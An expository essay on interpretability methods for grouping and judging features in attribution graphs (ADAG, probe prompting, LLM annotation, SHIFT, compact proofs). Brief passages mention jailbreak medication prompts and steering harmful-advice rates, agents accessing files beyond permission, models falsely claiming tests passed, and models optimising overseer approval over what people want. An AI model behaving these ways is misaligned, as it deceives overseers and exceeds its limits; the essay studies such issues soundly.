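An attribution graph is too large to read even when every feature has a label. Ameisen and colleagues report that a pruned graph often has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges. Many of the nodes are near-duplicates that respond to the same word or promote the same answer. Researchers therefore merge nodes that play the same role on the prompt into a single unit called a supernode. Each box in the published diagram for "DAG" is a supernode. According to *LLMs can annotate attribution graphs*, fully annotating one graph this way can take a researcher one to two hours.

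### Three features for "Digital"

In the acronym prompt, three features are active on the word "Digital". They respond to the word in different contexts and with different capitalization. The only relevant fact here is that "Digital" starts with a D, though those differences might matter in another text. All three features have positive edges to the same later nodes, so Ameisen and colleagues treat them as one.

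This merger is based on spelling, which an operator with only code numbers can't see. But the same operator could see that three nodes at one position feed the same later nodes, and merge them for that reason. If every group were like this one, grouping would be a structural step.

Other groups are harder to justify from the edges alone. Ameisen and colleagues group features that are active in similar contexts, have similar effects on the output, or have similar edges, depending on the claim they want to make about the mechanism. In their graph for "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", one supernode contains a feature for the pair "Michael Jordan", features for other celebrities, and a feature that responds more strongly to "synergy" than to Jordan. The last feature belongs in the group only because of its role on this prompt, so anyone comparing the texts that usually activate these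 features would leave it out.

They also tried to automate the grouping by clustering the features' decoder vectors and by clustering the table of edges. No automatic method covered the range of groupings they needed, probably because a clustering method fixes one kind of similarity in advance, while people change the criterion from one claim to the next.

Two of the requirements for grouping nodes into a supernode do not depend on meaning. The nodes should generally promote one another, and their effects on later nodes should have the same sign. If one feature raises the score of "Austin" by 2 and another lowers it by 2, a supernode containing both would seem to have no effect.

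Supernodes are necessary partly because of feature splitting. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and looked for a feature that was active on all of them, but each candidate was active on only some. Larger dictionaries had even more specific features. To discuss 'say "during"' as one unit, a researcher has to group features by hand, using different features for different prompts. This makes it difficult to check whether a mechanism carries over from one prompt to another.

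### Clustering neurons by what drives them and what they affect

In April 2026, *ADAG* introduced a method that adds verbal descriptions only at the end. It starts from a circuit of neurons and gives each neuron two lists of numbers for every prompt. The first list, the input attribution, measures how much of the neuron's value comes from each token of the prompt. The second, the output contribution, measures how much the neuron adds to each of the five most likely next tokens.

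For neurons $i$ and $j$ on prompt $c$, let $u_{ij}^{(c)}$ be the cosine between their input lists and $v_{ij}^{(c)}$ the cosine between their output lists. Write $[x]_+$ for $x$ with negative values set to zero. The similarity of the two neurons is

$$S_{ij} = \frac{1}{|C_{ij}|} \sum_{c \in C_{ij}} \frac{2\,[u_{ij}^{(c)}]_+\,[v_{ij}^{(c)}]_+}{[u_{ij}^{(c)}]_+ + [v_{ij}^{(c)}]_+}$$

where $C_{ij}$ is the set of prompts whose circuits contain both neurons. If there are no such prompts, the similarity is zero.

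The fraction is a harmonic mean, which is high only when both cosines are high. Cosines of 0.9 and 0.6 give 0.72. If the neurons have similar inputs but opposite effects, with cosines of 0.9 and −0.6, the result is 0, whereas an ordinary average would give 0.15. This separates neurons that promote an answer from those that suppress it.

A standard algorithm, spectral clustering, then divides the neurons so that similar ones tend to end up together. The researchers set the number of clusters by hand: 64 for questions about state capitals, 20 for a set of prompts about medication and 256 for addition. They compared several versions of the method on the capitals questions. With 64 clusters, the results included these:

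| Method | Variation in cluster size | Silhouette | Pairs with opposite effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADAG | 0.39 | 0.19 | 0.0% |
| Ordinary average in place of the harmonic mean | 0.40 | 0.14 | 0.5% |
| ADAG without normalization in the clustering | 3.05 | 0.20 | 11.7% |
| K-means on the combined lists | 4.16 | 0.02 | 10.3% |

The first score is the standard deviation of cluster size divided by the average size, so a low value means that no single cluster contains most of the neurons. The silhouette runs from −1 to 1 and measures how much closer neurons are to their own cluster than to the nearest other one. The last column counts pairs of neurons in the same cluster whose effects have opposite signs on every listed output.

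*ADAG* does very well on both balance and signs, but its silhouette of 0.19 is low, so many neurons lie near the border between clusters. The silhouette is computed from the same two lists as the clustering, so a good score would show that the clusters fit the method's own measure of similarity, not that the model uses them as units.

The clustering passes the token-renaming test because new code numbers change neither cosine. An operator without human concepts could also choose the number of clusters, for instance by comparing silhouette scores, but would not know whether 64 is enough to separate Texas from Oklahoma. People use human concepts before the clustering, when they choose questions about capitals, and a language model uses them afterward to describe each cluster.

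To test the descriptions, the researchers used eight groups that Arora and colleagues had assembled by hand for the Dallas question. An expert and a language model described each group, and simulation scoring gave these average correlations:

| What the description covers | Human | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Input attributions | 0.779 | 0.774 |
| Output contributions | 0.648 | 0.812 |

The model had an advantage because its figures use the best of 20 descriptions for each group, selected by the same score. Its input description for the group 'say Austin' still scored only 0.437, against 0.665 for the expert's. More importantly, people had already formed the groups, so the comparison tests how well the model names good groups and is no evidence that ADAG's own clusters are good.

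Interventions provide better evidence. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, Llama 3.1 8B gives "Austin" a probability of 96.5%. Setting the cluster labeled "Dallas Texas" to zero lowers this to 52.7% and raises "Oklahoma" to 22.1%. Without the cluster labeled "capital city first token", the model answers "Texas" with a probability of 93.4%. Most of the other clusters make little difference, and some are labeled with places unrelated to the question, such as "Hawaii Hilo".

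The label "Dallas Texas" suggests a weakness in the method. The human groups keep Dallas and Texas separate because the step from the city to the state is what makes this circuit interesting. ADAG's lists cover only the prompt and the output. The prompt doesn't mention Texas, so Texas neurons, like Dallas neurons, must get much of their activation from the token "Dallas". If a Dallas neuron and a Texas neuron also both promote "Austin", they get a high similarity score, even though one may be driving the other. Adding a question about Houston wouldn't necessarily help, because the similarity is averaged only over prompts where both neurons appear, and the Dallas neuron would probably be missing from the Houston circuit.

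The prompts about medication show a different problem, this one with the labels. In these prompts, a hurried user asks which of five leftover pills to take. They are variants of a jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model to ignore its safety training. On the original prompt, the model gave harmful advice in 28% of 50 responses. Zeroing a cluster of 13 neurons labeled "pills safety redirect" raised the rate to 88%, as the label suggests. But doubling a cluster labeled "safety refusal trigger", which an auditor relying on the label would expect to lower the rate, raised it to 66%.

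### Grouping by responses to written probes

*Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting* (Birardi and Paulo, 2026) uses human concepts from the start. A language model picks out the main concepts in a prompt, then writes four or five short probe prompts around them. For "The capital of the state containing Dallas is", the probes include "The capital city of Texas is Austin" and "A state in the United States is Texas".

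A program then records where each feature in the graph is most active on each probe. Fixed rules turn this record into one of four roles:

- A feature that peaks on the same content word in at least 80% of the probes, and on no other word, is a detector for that word.
- A feature from layer 7 or later that peaks on function words, such as "is" or "the", is a "Say" feature. The program searches up to seven tokens away for the content word that the feature seems to promote.
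- A feature whose activity is spread over much of the text represents a relationship.
- Most of the remaining features count as detectors for a broader concept.

Features with the same role and name form a supernode. The program names one feature in the Dallas graph "Say (capital)" because in the probes it peaks on "is", "the" and "as", each time before "capital". In the original prompt it peaks on "is", so that prompt alone would make it look like a feature for that word.

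Once the probes exist, an operator with code numbers could apply most of this procedure, because finding a peak is arithmetic and the name is copied from a token. The operator would still need someone else's list of 87 English function words. When Birardi and Paulo tried the program on a French prompt, the groups were incoherent until the two added French function words. The operator also could not have written the probes, which require most of the human knowledge used in the procedure.

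For the Dallas prompt, the program put 458 of 1,182 features into eight groups, and the graph had a completeness of 0.83. A published version of the same graph made by people, with 21 features in five groups, had a completeness of 0.70. The program's graph accounts for more of the computation but uses about 20 times as many features.

### Making the model answer for a different state

Intervening on a group should change the model's behavior predictably. Birardi and Paulo test this by swapping entities. To turn a question about Indiana into one about Minnesota, they suppress the groups for Indiana and amplify groups taken from the Minnesota graph. The swap succeeds if the model's continuation contains the Minnesota answer, Saint Paul.

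They compared the concept groups with two controls. One used random features from outside the relevant groups, with the same number of features in each layer. The other used the most influential features in the graphs, up to the same total influence as the concept groups. They ran the test on state capitals and on three smaller sets of questions, about the authors of books, the founders of companies and the first names of painters:

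| Questions | Pairs | Concept groups | Random features | Equally influential features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US states | 2,450 | 72.8% | 0.7% | 4.2% |
| Books | 90 | 77.8% | 0.0% | 4.4% |
| Products | 132 | 41.7% | 7.6% | 1.1% |
| Paintings | 90 | 18.9% | 1.1% | 7.1% |

The result for paintings is weak. The influence control covered only 56 of those 90 pairs, and on these the difference between the control and the concept groups could easily be due to chance. Birardi and Paulo point out that first names like "Claude" and "Pablo" have many associations apart from painting.

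On the state questions, the random features removed the original answer in 84% of cases, nearly as often as the concept groups did at default settings (93%), but they almost never produced the intended new answer. Almost any large disturbance can remove an answer, whereas producing a particular replacement requires features that carry the right information. The drop in "Austin" when ADAG's "Dallas Texas" cluster is turned off is therefore fairly weak evidence for that cluster.

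The 72.8% figure is a best case. For each pair, Birardi and Paulo tried all seven combinations of city, state and capital groups, searched for a better strength when a swap failed, and kept the best result. With all three groups and the default strength, 31.4% of the swaps succeeded. That is still far above the 4.2% for influential features, even though the strength was searched for those. For books, only 6.7% of the default swaps succeeded, barely more than the control's 4.4%. Swapping the book and the author but not the character raised the rate to 66.7%, without any search.

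So a large part of the benefit comes from being able to leave some features out. This wasn't possible with the influential features, which went in as one undivided set. In an earlier version of the experiment, with Dallas as the target, Birardi and Paulo sorted the 200 most influential Dallas features by the program's concept labels and tried the same seven combinations. The swap then worked from 82% of the other states, compared with 2% when the same 200 features went in as a single set. They reasonably rejected this version as a control because it borrowed the labels, but it also shows that selecting features by influence can find useful ones and that the hard part is dividing them.

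Only the Dallas graph had a human grouping, so the comparison between program and people uses only one target graph. Both conditions used the program's groups for the state being replaced. Swaps from the 49 other states produced "Austin" 40 times with the program's groups and 38 times with the human groups. Swaps with the human groups amplified an average of 4 features, against about 97 with the program's. When Birardi and Paulo shuffled the labels on the human groups, none of the 49 swaps worked.

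Some failures show that a label can overstate what a group of features represents. In a swap from Windows to Oculus, a maker of virtual reality headsets, amplifying the "company" features should have led the model to name the founder, Palmer Luckey. Instead, the model produced "Rift", an Oculus product. The "company" features apparently identify the product more than the company.

### Grouping by reading the labels

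The most direct approach is to give a language model the feature descriptions and ask it to sort them into groups. In *LLMs can annotate attribution graphs*, Patel, Zhang and Hu do this with GPT-5 mini, using graphs from Gemma-2-2B. GPT-5 mini first describes each feature in the usual way, from example texts and promoted tokens. It then proposes groups for the 50 most influential features, assigns the rest in batches, and makes a final pass to merge or drop groups. A small graph costs about 5 cents to annotate and a dense one about 60 cents, so the researchers could afford to annotate graphs for 1,000 Wikipedia prompts.

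This method relies on concepts and judgments of relevance at every stage. The model is instructed to leave out features with no meaningful connection to the prompt or the answer, and to discard nearly all groups that concern grammar. It is given the prompt and the three most likely next tokens, but not the features' layers, positions or edges. If the words were replaced with code numbers, the model would have no basis for grouping the features.

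Patel, Zhang and Hu compared its groups with human-made ones on 15 graphs. In one test, a judge model read a description of a group and had to pick out the only one of ten feature descriptions that belonged to it. In the other, the judge had to pick the five texts out of ten that activate features in the group.

| Groups | Correct member chosen | Correct texts chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 66.6% | 81.8% |
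| Model, 50 most influential features | 80.8% | 81.7% |
| Model, all features | 93.4% | 83.2% |
| Random | 22.1% | 54.7% |
| Guessing | 10% | 50% |

The first test favors the model's groups because GPT-5 mini formed them by comparing descriptions, which is also how the judge evaluates them. People may have joined two features because of their edges, which the judge isn't shown. The model's advantage almost disappears in the second test, which uses the texts themselves. With Claude Haiku 4.5 as the judge, the human groups scored slightly higher on this test, at 72.0% to 70.9%.

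The method also did well on 100 questions about capitals, half about US states and half about countries. In 97 of them it found a group for the intermediate step, such as Texas for the Dallas question. In two others the right features were present but the model missed them, and in the last the pruned graph contained none. A model that reads "Dallas" and "Austin" could guess that there should be a Texas group, so the name alone is weak evidence. The researchers therefore intervened on the groups. Suppressing them made the right answer less likely, and doubling them made it more likely.

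The group labels revealed little about how the model does arithmetic. Patel, Zhang and Hu ran their method on about 200 addition problems, which gave 1,885 groups. A judge model classified 65% of these as naming surface tokens, such as a digit or a plus sign, and another 29% as promoting numbers in general. Only 12 groups named an arithmetic mechanism. This did not lower the scores much, and on a sample of 20 graphs the judge picked the right member 87% of the time. The groups were coherent, but they left out the separate paths for the last digit and the rough size of the sum.

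*ADAG* recovered more of this structure from Llama 3.1 8B. For 18 + 24, one of its clusters was active mainly when the sum was near 40 or 140, and another when the sum was even. The clustering may not be the only reason for the better result, because ADAG had data from all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100, while GPT-5 mini had descriptions based on general text. General text can mislead people too. Ameisen and colleagues at first thought a feature for adding a 6 and a 9 was for sums ending in 5, because of what came next in the example texts.

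### How to compare the three methods fairly

The swap test shows that groups built around concepts give much better control than raw influence does, but not that the grouping step needs concepts. Birardi and Paulo did not compare their groups with groups from any clustering method, because they saw no standard one to use, and nobody has run the swap test on ADAG's clusters. Comparing the published results can't show whether concepts are needed either, because the three methods used different models or different units.

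A direct comparison would start from one model, one dictionary and one set of attribution graphs. ADAG's method can work with units other than neurons, so all the groupings could use the same features. Researchers would divide these features by ADAG's clustering, by the probe rules, by reading labels, and at random, with the same number of groups and similar group sizes each time. The random division is important because it would also allow groups to be left out, which the undivided set of influential features did not.

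The choice of groups to swap needs a new rule. The program currently uses labels, matching the "state" group in one graph with the "state" group in another, but ADAG's clusters have no names at that stage. One could instead rank the groups in each graph by how much they contribute to that graph's answer and how little they contribute to the answers of other graphs. Every method would use this rule, with the same number of attempts and the same limit on total influence. The researchers would choose the settings on half of the pairs and report results on the other half. An operator working with code numbers could run all of this, including the scoring, given the questions and the codes of their answers.

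If ADAG's clusters did about as well as the concept groups, concepts would be needed to choose the questions and interpret the results, but not to form the groups. If the clusters did no better than random groups, this kind of structural information would not be enough for the task, though a better clustering method might still succeed.

Swaps alone would miss the problem with "Dallas Texas", because moving the city and the state together also produces "Austin". The test should therefore include two cities from each state. Texas features should be active for both Dallas and Houston, while Dallas features should be active for Dallas but not Houston. Counting how often each method groups the two kinds together would show whether it preserves the intermediate step, and the count requires no knowledge of geography.

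The comparison should also include addition, with swaps that aim to change only the last digit of a sum. Reading labels would probably do badly there, but ADAG's clusters might not do much better. When the researchers zeroed or doubled each cluster in the circuit for 18 + 24, one at a time, the model's top answer was still 42 every time.

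## Judging which features matter

An attribution graph gives every feature an influence score, which is one way to rank how much the features matter. Whether a feature should have that influence, or whether anyone should care, depends on a standard that someone brings to the model. For example, an engineer who finds that a hiring model's output depends heavily on a feature for women's names can't tell from the score whether that feature should have any effect at all. A researcher with a thousand graphs also can't tell from the scores which graphs are worth studying.

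### Nurses, professors and gender

Marks and colleagues designed an experiment in which some features affect a classifier's output but are irrelevant to its task. In their method, SHIFT (Spurious Human-interpretable Feature Trimming), a person inspects the features in the classifier's circuit and removes the irrelevant ones.

The classifier reads a short professional biography and decides whether its subject is a professor or a nurse. The biographies come from Bias in Bios, a public dataset that records each person's profession and gender. The researchers trained the classifier only on male professors and female nurses, so it could get every training example right by learning either profession or gender. They tested it on equal numbers of male professors, male nurses, female professors and female nurses.

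The classifier is a linear probe, which averages a language model's activations over the whole biography and computes a weighted sum. With Pythia-70M, the probe had mostly learned gender. It got the profession right for only 61.9% of the balanced set, but 87.4% of its answers were right if we read "professor" as a guess of "man" and "nurse" as a guess of "woman".

The researchers then searched for the SAE features that most affected the classifier's accuracy on the training biographies. They found 67 in Pythia-70M and 46 in Gemma-2-2B. After reading the texts that activated each one most and the tokens it promoted, they judged 55 of the 67 and 43 of the 46 irrelevant to profession. For example, they removed a feature that was active on words about women and promoted "husband" and "née", but kept one that was active on "nurse" and "RN" (registered nurse). After setting the irrelevant features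 to zero, they could also retrain the probe on the same biographies.

The table gives accuracy on the balanced set, in percent. "Worst" is the lowest profession accuracy among the four combinations of profession and gender.

| Method | Pythia: profession | Gender | Worst | Gemma: profession | Gender | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 61.9 | 87.4 | 24.4 | 67.7 | 81.9 | 18.2 |
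| Random features removed | 61.8 | 87.5 | 24.4 | 67.3 | 82.3 | 18.0 |
| Keyword classifier | 83.3 | 60.1 | 67.7 | 90.2 | 50.1 | 86.7 |
| SHIFT | 88.5 | 54.0 | 76.0 | 76.0 | 51.5 | 50.0 |
| SHIFT with retraining | 93.1 | 52.0 | 89.0 | 95.0 | 52.4 | 92.9 |
| Neurons chosen with the balanced set | 75.5 | 73.2 | 41.5 | 65.1 | 84.3 | 5.6 |
| Features chosen with the balanced set | 88.5 | 54.3 | 62.9 | 80.8 | 53.7 | 56.7 |
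| Classifier trained on the balanced set | 93.0 | 49.4 | 91.9 | 95.0 | 50.6 | 93.1 |

With retraining, SHIFT did about as well as a classifier trained on the balanced set, and its answers were almost unrelated to gender. Retraining did not bring the bias back, even though gender still predicted every training label, because the features that carried gender had been turned off. On Gemma, much of the gain came from retraining. Without it, SHIFT did worse than the keyword classifier, which uses only a biography's similarity to 20 words that people chose, such as "hospital" and "tenure".

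Marks and colleagues also tried to apply SHIFT to neurons but gave up, because they could interpret almost none of them and so couldn't judge which to remove.

The task may be too easy to show that SAEs are useful. A post on the Alignment Forum, *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios*, reports that deleting pronouns and gendered titles from the training biographies works about as well as SHIFT. After this deletion, a probe on layer 1 of Pythia-70M reached 93.7% accuracy, with 89.2% for the worst group. On layer 4, which Marks and colleagues used, the same deletion gave only 86.5%.

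That is a fair criticism of the experiment as evidence for SAEs. But someone still has to use judgment, because deciding to delete "she" takes the same knowledge as deciding to remove a feature for women. An operator who saw only code numbers would find many that are more common in the nurses' biographies, but couldn't tell which meant "she" and which meant "nurse".

### Having a language model read the features

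Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks*, replaced the human reader with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For each feature, Claude received five texts and the five tokens that the feature promoted most. It then rated, from 0 to 4, how closely the feature was related to each concept on a list that included gender and several professions. A program removed the features that strongly affected the classifier but Claude rated as unrelated to the concept the researchers wanted to keep.

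To check the ratings, the researchers labeled 60 examples themselves and adjusted the prompt where Claude disagreed. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is how often the two raters agree and $p_e$ is how often they would agree by chance. If they agree 80% of the time and would agree 60% of the time by chance, kappa is 0.5. Even after the adjustments, kappa was only 0.44 for gender and 0.58 for profession. Claude tended to miss features that were related to a concept.

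The researchers decided that gender was the problem. They had listed the concepts and chosen which one to keep before Claude read the features. They also offer a faster version without a judge, which trains a second probe to predict gender and removes the features that affect that probe most. This version can skip reading the features only because someone has already labeled the gender in every biography. *Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) uses it as a benchmark.

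Newer methods automate other parts of the work. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) finds a smaller circuit for the biographies task in much less time than SHIFT, but people still pick out the gender features by hand. In *Circuit Oracle*, Tan, Kabir and colleagues have AI agents explore an attribution graph to answer questions such as "Is this prediction driven by spurious features?" The agents matched or beat methods that didn't use the graph. Recognizing spurious features requires knowing what the prediction is for, however, and the agents receive their task in ordinary language.

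### Two features with equal influence

A small example shows why the graph alone can't supply the judgment. Suppose a classifier uses two features. The gender feature $g$ is 1 when a biography contains words such as "she", and the medical feature $m$ is 1 when it contains words such as "patient". Otherwise they are 0. The classifier computes

$$s = 2g + 2m - 1$$

and answers "nurse" if $s$ is positive. In training, every female nurse has $g = m = 1$ and a score of 3, and every male professor has $g = m = 0$ and a score of −1. Removing either feature lowers a nurse's score from 3 to 1 and leaves a professor's at −1.

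The two features therefore have the same coefficients, the same edges to the output and the same influence. Swapping their names would leave the graph unchanged. Any rule that uses only the graph has to treat them alike, so it can remove both, remove neither, or pick one at random. In a real circuit the two would not be exactly equal, and a rule such as "remove the stronger feature" would select one, but the stronger feature isn't always the illegitimate one.

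On the balanced set, the two possible edits have different effects:

| Biography | Both features | Gender removed | Medical removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Female nurse | Nurse | Nurse | Nurse |
| Male nurse | Nurse | Nurse | Professor |
| Female professor | Nurse | Professor | Nurse |
| Male professor | Professor | Professor | Professor |

Removing the gender feature gives a perfect classifier of profession. Removing the medical feature gives a perfect classifier of gender.

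Karvonen and colleagues found both cases in real models. Their probes on Pythia-70M relied mostly on gender, so they removed gender features, and profession accuracy for professors and nurses rose from 72% to 91%. On Gemma-2-2B, the probes relied mostly on profession. To get a useful test there, they reversed the goal and removed profession features, which raised gender accuracy from 64% to 83% and lowered profession accuracy from 86% to 65%. These are the best results from any of their SAEs. Which signal a probe learned depended partly on the batch size in training.

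Neither edit makes the classifier better in every respect, and no edit could do so for a nearly optimal classifier. For male professors and female nurses, an answer that is right about profession is also right about gender. For female professors and male nurses, every answer is right about one and wrong about the other, so the two accuracies can add up to at most 150% on a balanced set. The original Pythia classifier of Marks and colleagues had a total of 149.3%, so almost any gain in profession accuracy had to lower gender accuracy, and that trade is an improvement only if one wants the classifier to identify professions.

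Using the same information can also be legitimate in one task and not in another. In *Measuring Mechanistic Independence*, Shan and Mueller (2025) removed features from Gemma-2-9B that contributed to race and gender stereotypes about professions. The model could still recognize demographic groups from names just as well, which the researchers intended.

### Biographies where gender and profession come apart

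An operator can also get numbers from outside the graph. For example, the gender and medical features behave differently on biographies of male nurses and female professors, and the operator can measure that difference without knowing what either feature means.

Marks and colleagues also tested choosing features without reading them. They removed the same number of features, choosing those that contributed most to *gender* accuracy on the balanced set. On Pythia, this gave the same profession accuracy as human judgment, 88.5%, but lower accuracy on the worst group, 62.9% compared with 76.0%. On Gemma, it did somewhat better than human judgment without retraining. *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) also replaced human judgment with this kind of measurement, trying every number of features from 1 to 200.

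So a suitable second dataset can remove the need to name any features. But the balanced dataset has one column of labels for profession and another for gender. An operator who saw them only as column A and column B could find the features for each, but someone would have to tell them which column to keep.

The operator could build part of the dataset alone, by searching unlabeled biographies for texts on which only one of the two features is active. These would be biographies of male nurses and female professors. The operator still couldn't tell whether a text with medical words and no "she" should count as a nurse or a professor. One answer from someone who understands the task would be enough to decide between the two features. The human contribution can therefore be very small, one bit in this example, but the operator can't get it from the activations.

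Someone also has to think of balancing for gender. Suppose the nurses' biographies come mostly from hospital websites and the professors' from university websites. A set balanced only for gender would leave this difference in place, and a feature that detects a hospital's page layout would look legitimate. To balance the set for website as well, someone has to suspect that the website matters and decide that it shouldn't. Reading the features helps here, because the reader may notice a signal nobody thought to test. Marks and colleagues present this as a strength of SHIFT, although in their experiment they knew about gender from the start.

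### Searching a thousand graphs for something interesting

A feature can also matter because researchers learn something from it. *LLMs can annotate attribution graphs* describes a search for such cases in Gemma-2-2B, using random Wikipedia articles. Patel, Zhang and Hu cut sentences off after 8 to 15 words and kept 1,000 of them, half with the preceding sentence as context. They required the model's top prediction to match the actual next word, with a probability of at most 80%, and excluded words such as "the".

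After their program had grouped the features in each graph, GPT-5.4 scored the graph from 1 to 10 on five criteria that the researchers had written:

- an intermediate concept that is in neither the prompt nor the answer, or a chain of several steps
- several candidate answers or pathways at once
- concepts more abstract than the words of the prompt
- a mechanism that a knowledgeable person would not have predicted
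- any other structure worth a researcher's attention

The scores reduced the 1,000 graphs to ten, which people then reviewed. They found two of the ten interesting.

One of the two prompts was "Soon after leaving the city, the highway begins to follow the North", which the model continued with "Fork". The prompt doesn't mention water, but many features for rivers and streams were active. When the researchers let the model continue, it wrote "Fork of the Flathead River", so they suggest that it was already planning to name a river. Suppressing the river features and checking whether "Fork" became less likely would be a stronger test. The other prompt ended "won the Academy Award for Best". The model answered "Animated", but the graph also had groups for other award categories, such as documentaries, which suggests that the model was considering several answers in parallel.

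Two finds from ten reviews is a good result for a few hours of reading, but it doesn't show how well the scores work. Nobody reviewed the other 990 graphs or a random ten for comparison, so GPT-5.4 could have scored many more interesting graphs too low. The criteria also favor discoveries like earlier ones, because the instructions to GPT-5.4 explain several criteria with known examples, including the Texas features in the Dallas question.

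An operator with code numbers could approximate some of the criteria, such as by looking for influential features that promote a token found in neither the prompt nor the answer. The fourth criterion is different because it compares the graph with what a knowledgeable person would expect. The operator could look for graphs that differ from most others, but they may differ for uninteresting reasons.

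### Standards that a program can apply

For some tasks, a program can decide whether the result is good. A proof checker accepts or rejects a formal proof by applying fixed rules to its symbols. A computer program crashes or it doesn't, and the rules of chess determine who has lost. In these cases, an operator can score a feature's relevance without human concepts. Let $F(M)$ be the share of a model's attempts that fail and $F(M \setminus i)$ the share that fail with feature $i$ removed. The feature's contribution to failure is

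$$R_i = F(M) - F(M \setminus i)$$

Suppose a model writes 200 proofs and the checker rejects 60. With one feature removed from the model, the checker rejects 36 of 200, so $R_i$ is 0.30 − 0.18 = 0.12. Chance typically shifts this difference by about 0.04, so 0.12 would be good evidence that the feature raises the rejection rate if the operator had picked it in advance. Among thousands of features, some would reach 0.12 by chance, so the operator should retest the best candidates on new problems.

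This also distinguishes between the two features with equal influence. If both strongly affect the next line of a proof, but the checker accepts more proofs only when a particular one is removed, the operator knows which one to remove. If the tokens are code numbers, the checker needs a table that translates them into symbols, but the operator doesn't have to understand the proof.

People still chose the standard, just as they chose to classify professions, but they can write this standard down once as a rule that a program applies to every new case. For gender labels, a person or a language model has to recognize the gender in each new biography.

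A formal standard can still miss what people want. If the standard is that programs don't crash, a feature that makes the model write trivial programs would appear helpful, because a program that does nothing never crashes. Similarly, a proof checker confirms that a proof establishes the stated theorem, but it doesn't check whether that theorem is the one someone needed.

### Which safety questions have such a standard

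Some safety questions are close to proof checking, while others have only a small part that a program can check:

| Question | What a program can check | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Does the model's code crash? | The result of running it | Whether the code does what the user wanted |
| Did an agent open files outside its permitted folder? | The log of opened files | Why it did so, and whether any harm followed |
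| Did the model reveal a certain password? | Whether the output contains that string | Hints and paraphrases |
| Is the model biased? | Differences in results between labeled groups | Which groups to compare, and which differences are unfair |
| Is the output harmful? | Whether it contains forbidden strings | What people could do with it, and to whom |
| Is the model deceiving someone? | Whether a statement contradicts a record | What the model represents as true, and whether it aims to mislead |

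Much of bias can be measured, but not all of it. In the biographies example, the accuracies of 61.9% and 87.4% come from simple counting, and they indicate a problem only because the classifier was supposed to ignore gender. Harm is even harder to measure, because the same paragraph about a poison can help a doctor or a murderer.

A program can sometimes catch a false statement, such as a claim that all the tests passed when the log shows a failure, but this doesn't settle whether the model was lying or had misread the log. Probes for truthfulness don't avoid the problem, since they too start from a human concept. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* traced the features behind such probes and found a few that appear in the circuits for several concepts. These features mark a neutral, analytic or factual tone, and they push a text's score toward "truthful" and away from "toxic". But a falsehood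 written in the style of an encyclopedia has the same tone, and only someone who knows that tone and truth are different would object to scoring it as truthful.

A second dataset is also hardest to get when the concern is deceit. The Alignment Forum post urges researchers to test SHIFT on a pair of goals that matters for safety: doing what people want and doing what looks good to them. Marks and colleagues mention the worry that when developers train an advanced model with human feedback, good behavior and the overseer's approval may predict the reward equally well. Separating the two requires cases where overseers approve of something bad, with labels from someone who wasn't fooled. In mathematics, a proof checker can supply such labels by rejecting proofs that convinced human readers, but no such checker exists for advice about a marriage or an election.

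## Working without names and recovering names from structure

When a program can check the result, an operator can sometimes complete an entire investigation using parts of a model that nobody has named. The result can still be useful to people. For example, it can be a guarantee about the model, or a program that does the same job as the model.

### Proving that a model is accurate

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, used a model's mechanism to shorten a mathematical proof about its accuracy. They trained 151 tiny transformers, each with one attention head and no MLP, to read four numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. The statement to prove has the form

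$$\mathbb{E}_t\big[f(M(t))\big] \ge b$$

where $t$ is a random input, $f$ is 1 if the model $M$ answers correctly and 0 if it doesn't, and $b$ is the guaranteed accuracy.

The obvious proof runs the model on all $64^4$ inputs, about 16.8 million. This gives the exact accuracy, 99.92% on average, but every additional number in the input would multiply the work by at least 64.

A shorter proof uses the fact that the attention head gives more attention to larger numbers and copies what it attends to. Raising a number by 1 multiplies its attention relative to the other numbers by about 3.4. A 50 therefore gets practically all the attention when the other three numbers are 40s, but only $1/(1 + 3/3.44)$, or 53%, when they are 49s. This "cubic" proof checks only inputs with at most three different numbers (the largest, the last and one other) and uses them to bound the results for all the rest.

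| Proof | Estimated operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Every input | $2^{47}$ | 0.999 |
| Cubic | $2^{25}$ | 0.953 |
| Subcubic | $2^{21}$ | 0.702 |
| Subcubic, with simplified attention | $2^{22}$ | 0.675 |
| The same, with a cruder bound on what the simplification leaves out | $2^{22}$ | 0.284 |

The cubic proof takes about four million times less computation than the exhaustive one, and its bound is less than five percentage points lower. The bounds from shorter proofs fall much further. One pattern in the table of attention scores is about 600 times as strong as the next, so a natural simplification is to keep that pattern and treat the rest as noise. The proof must then allow for the worst way the noise could combine, even if it rarely combines that way.

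People reverse-engineered the model and designed the 102 proof strategies, and a computer did the checking. The finished proof needs only a table of right answers, not labels. An operator who saw only codes for the numbers could recover the numbers' order by sorting the codes by how much attention they receive. But the operator couldn't tell which end of the order is the top, because the same model outputs the smallest number if the order is read backward.

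*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) presents compact proofs as a way to grade mechanistic explanations from any source: a verifier takes the weights and the explanation, and returns a worst-case bound. The main obstacle to wider use was that someone had to write a new proof for each model and task. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) shows how to build one automatically from a crosscoder, a relative of the SAE that uses one set of features to reconstruct the activations at many layers. If $\varepsilon^l$ bounds the error at layer $l$, then

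$$\varepsilon^l \le K^l \varepsilon^{l-1} + e^l$$

where $K^l$ is the most that the layer can magnify an existing error and $e^l$ is the new error it adds. Suppose every layer can double an error and adds 0.1. The bound is 0.1 after one layer, 0.3 after two and more than 100 after ten.

That is roughly what happens in practice. On a 33-million-parameter model that writes children's stories, the method gives a meaningful bound for a single MLP layer but not for the whole model. Part of the new error comes from several features acting on the same neuron. Normally the strongest feature accounts for 30% of the total input from features to a neuron. Penalizing the other features during training raised this to 60% with almost no loss in reconstruction quality, so there is some room for improvement.

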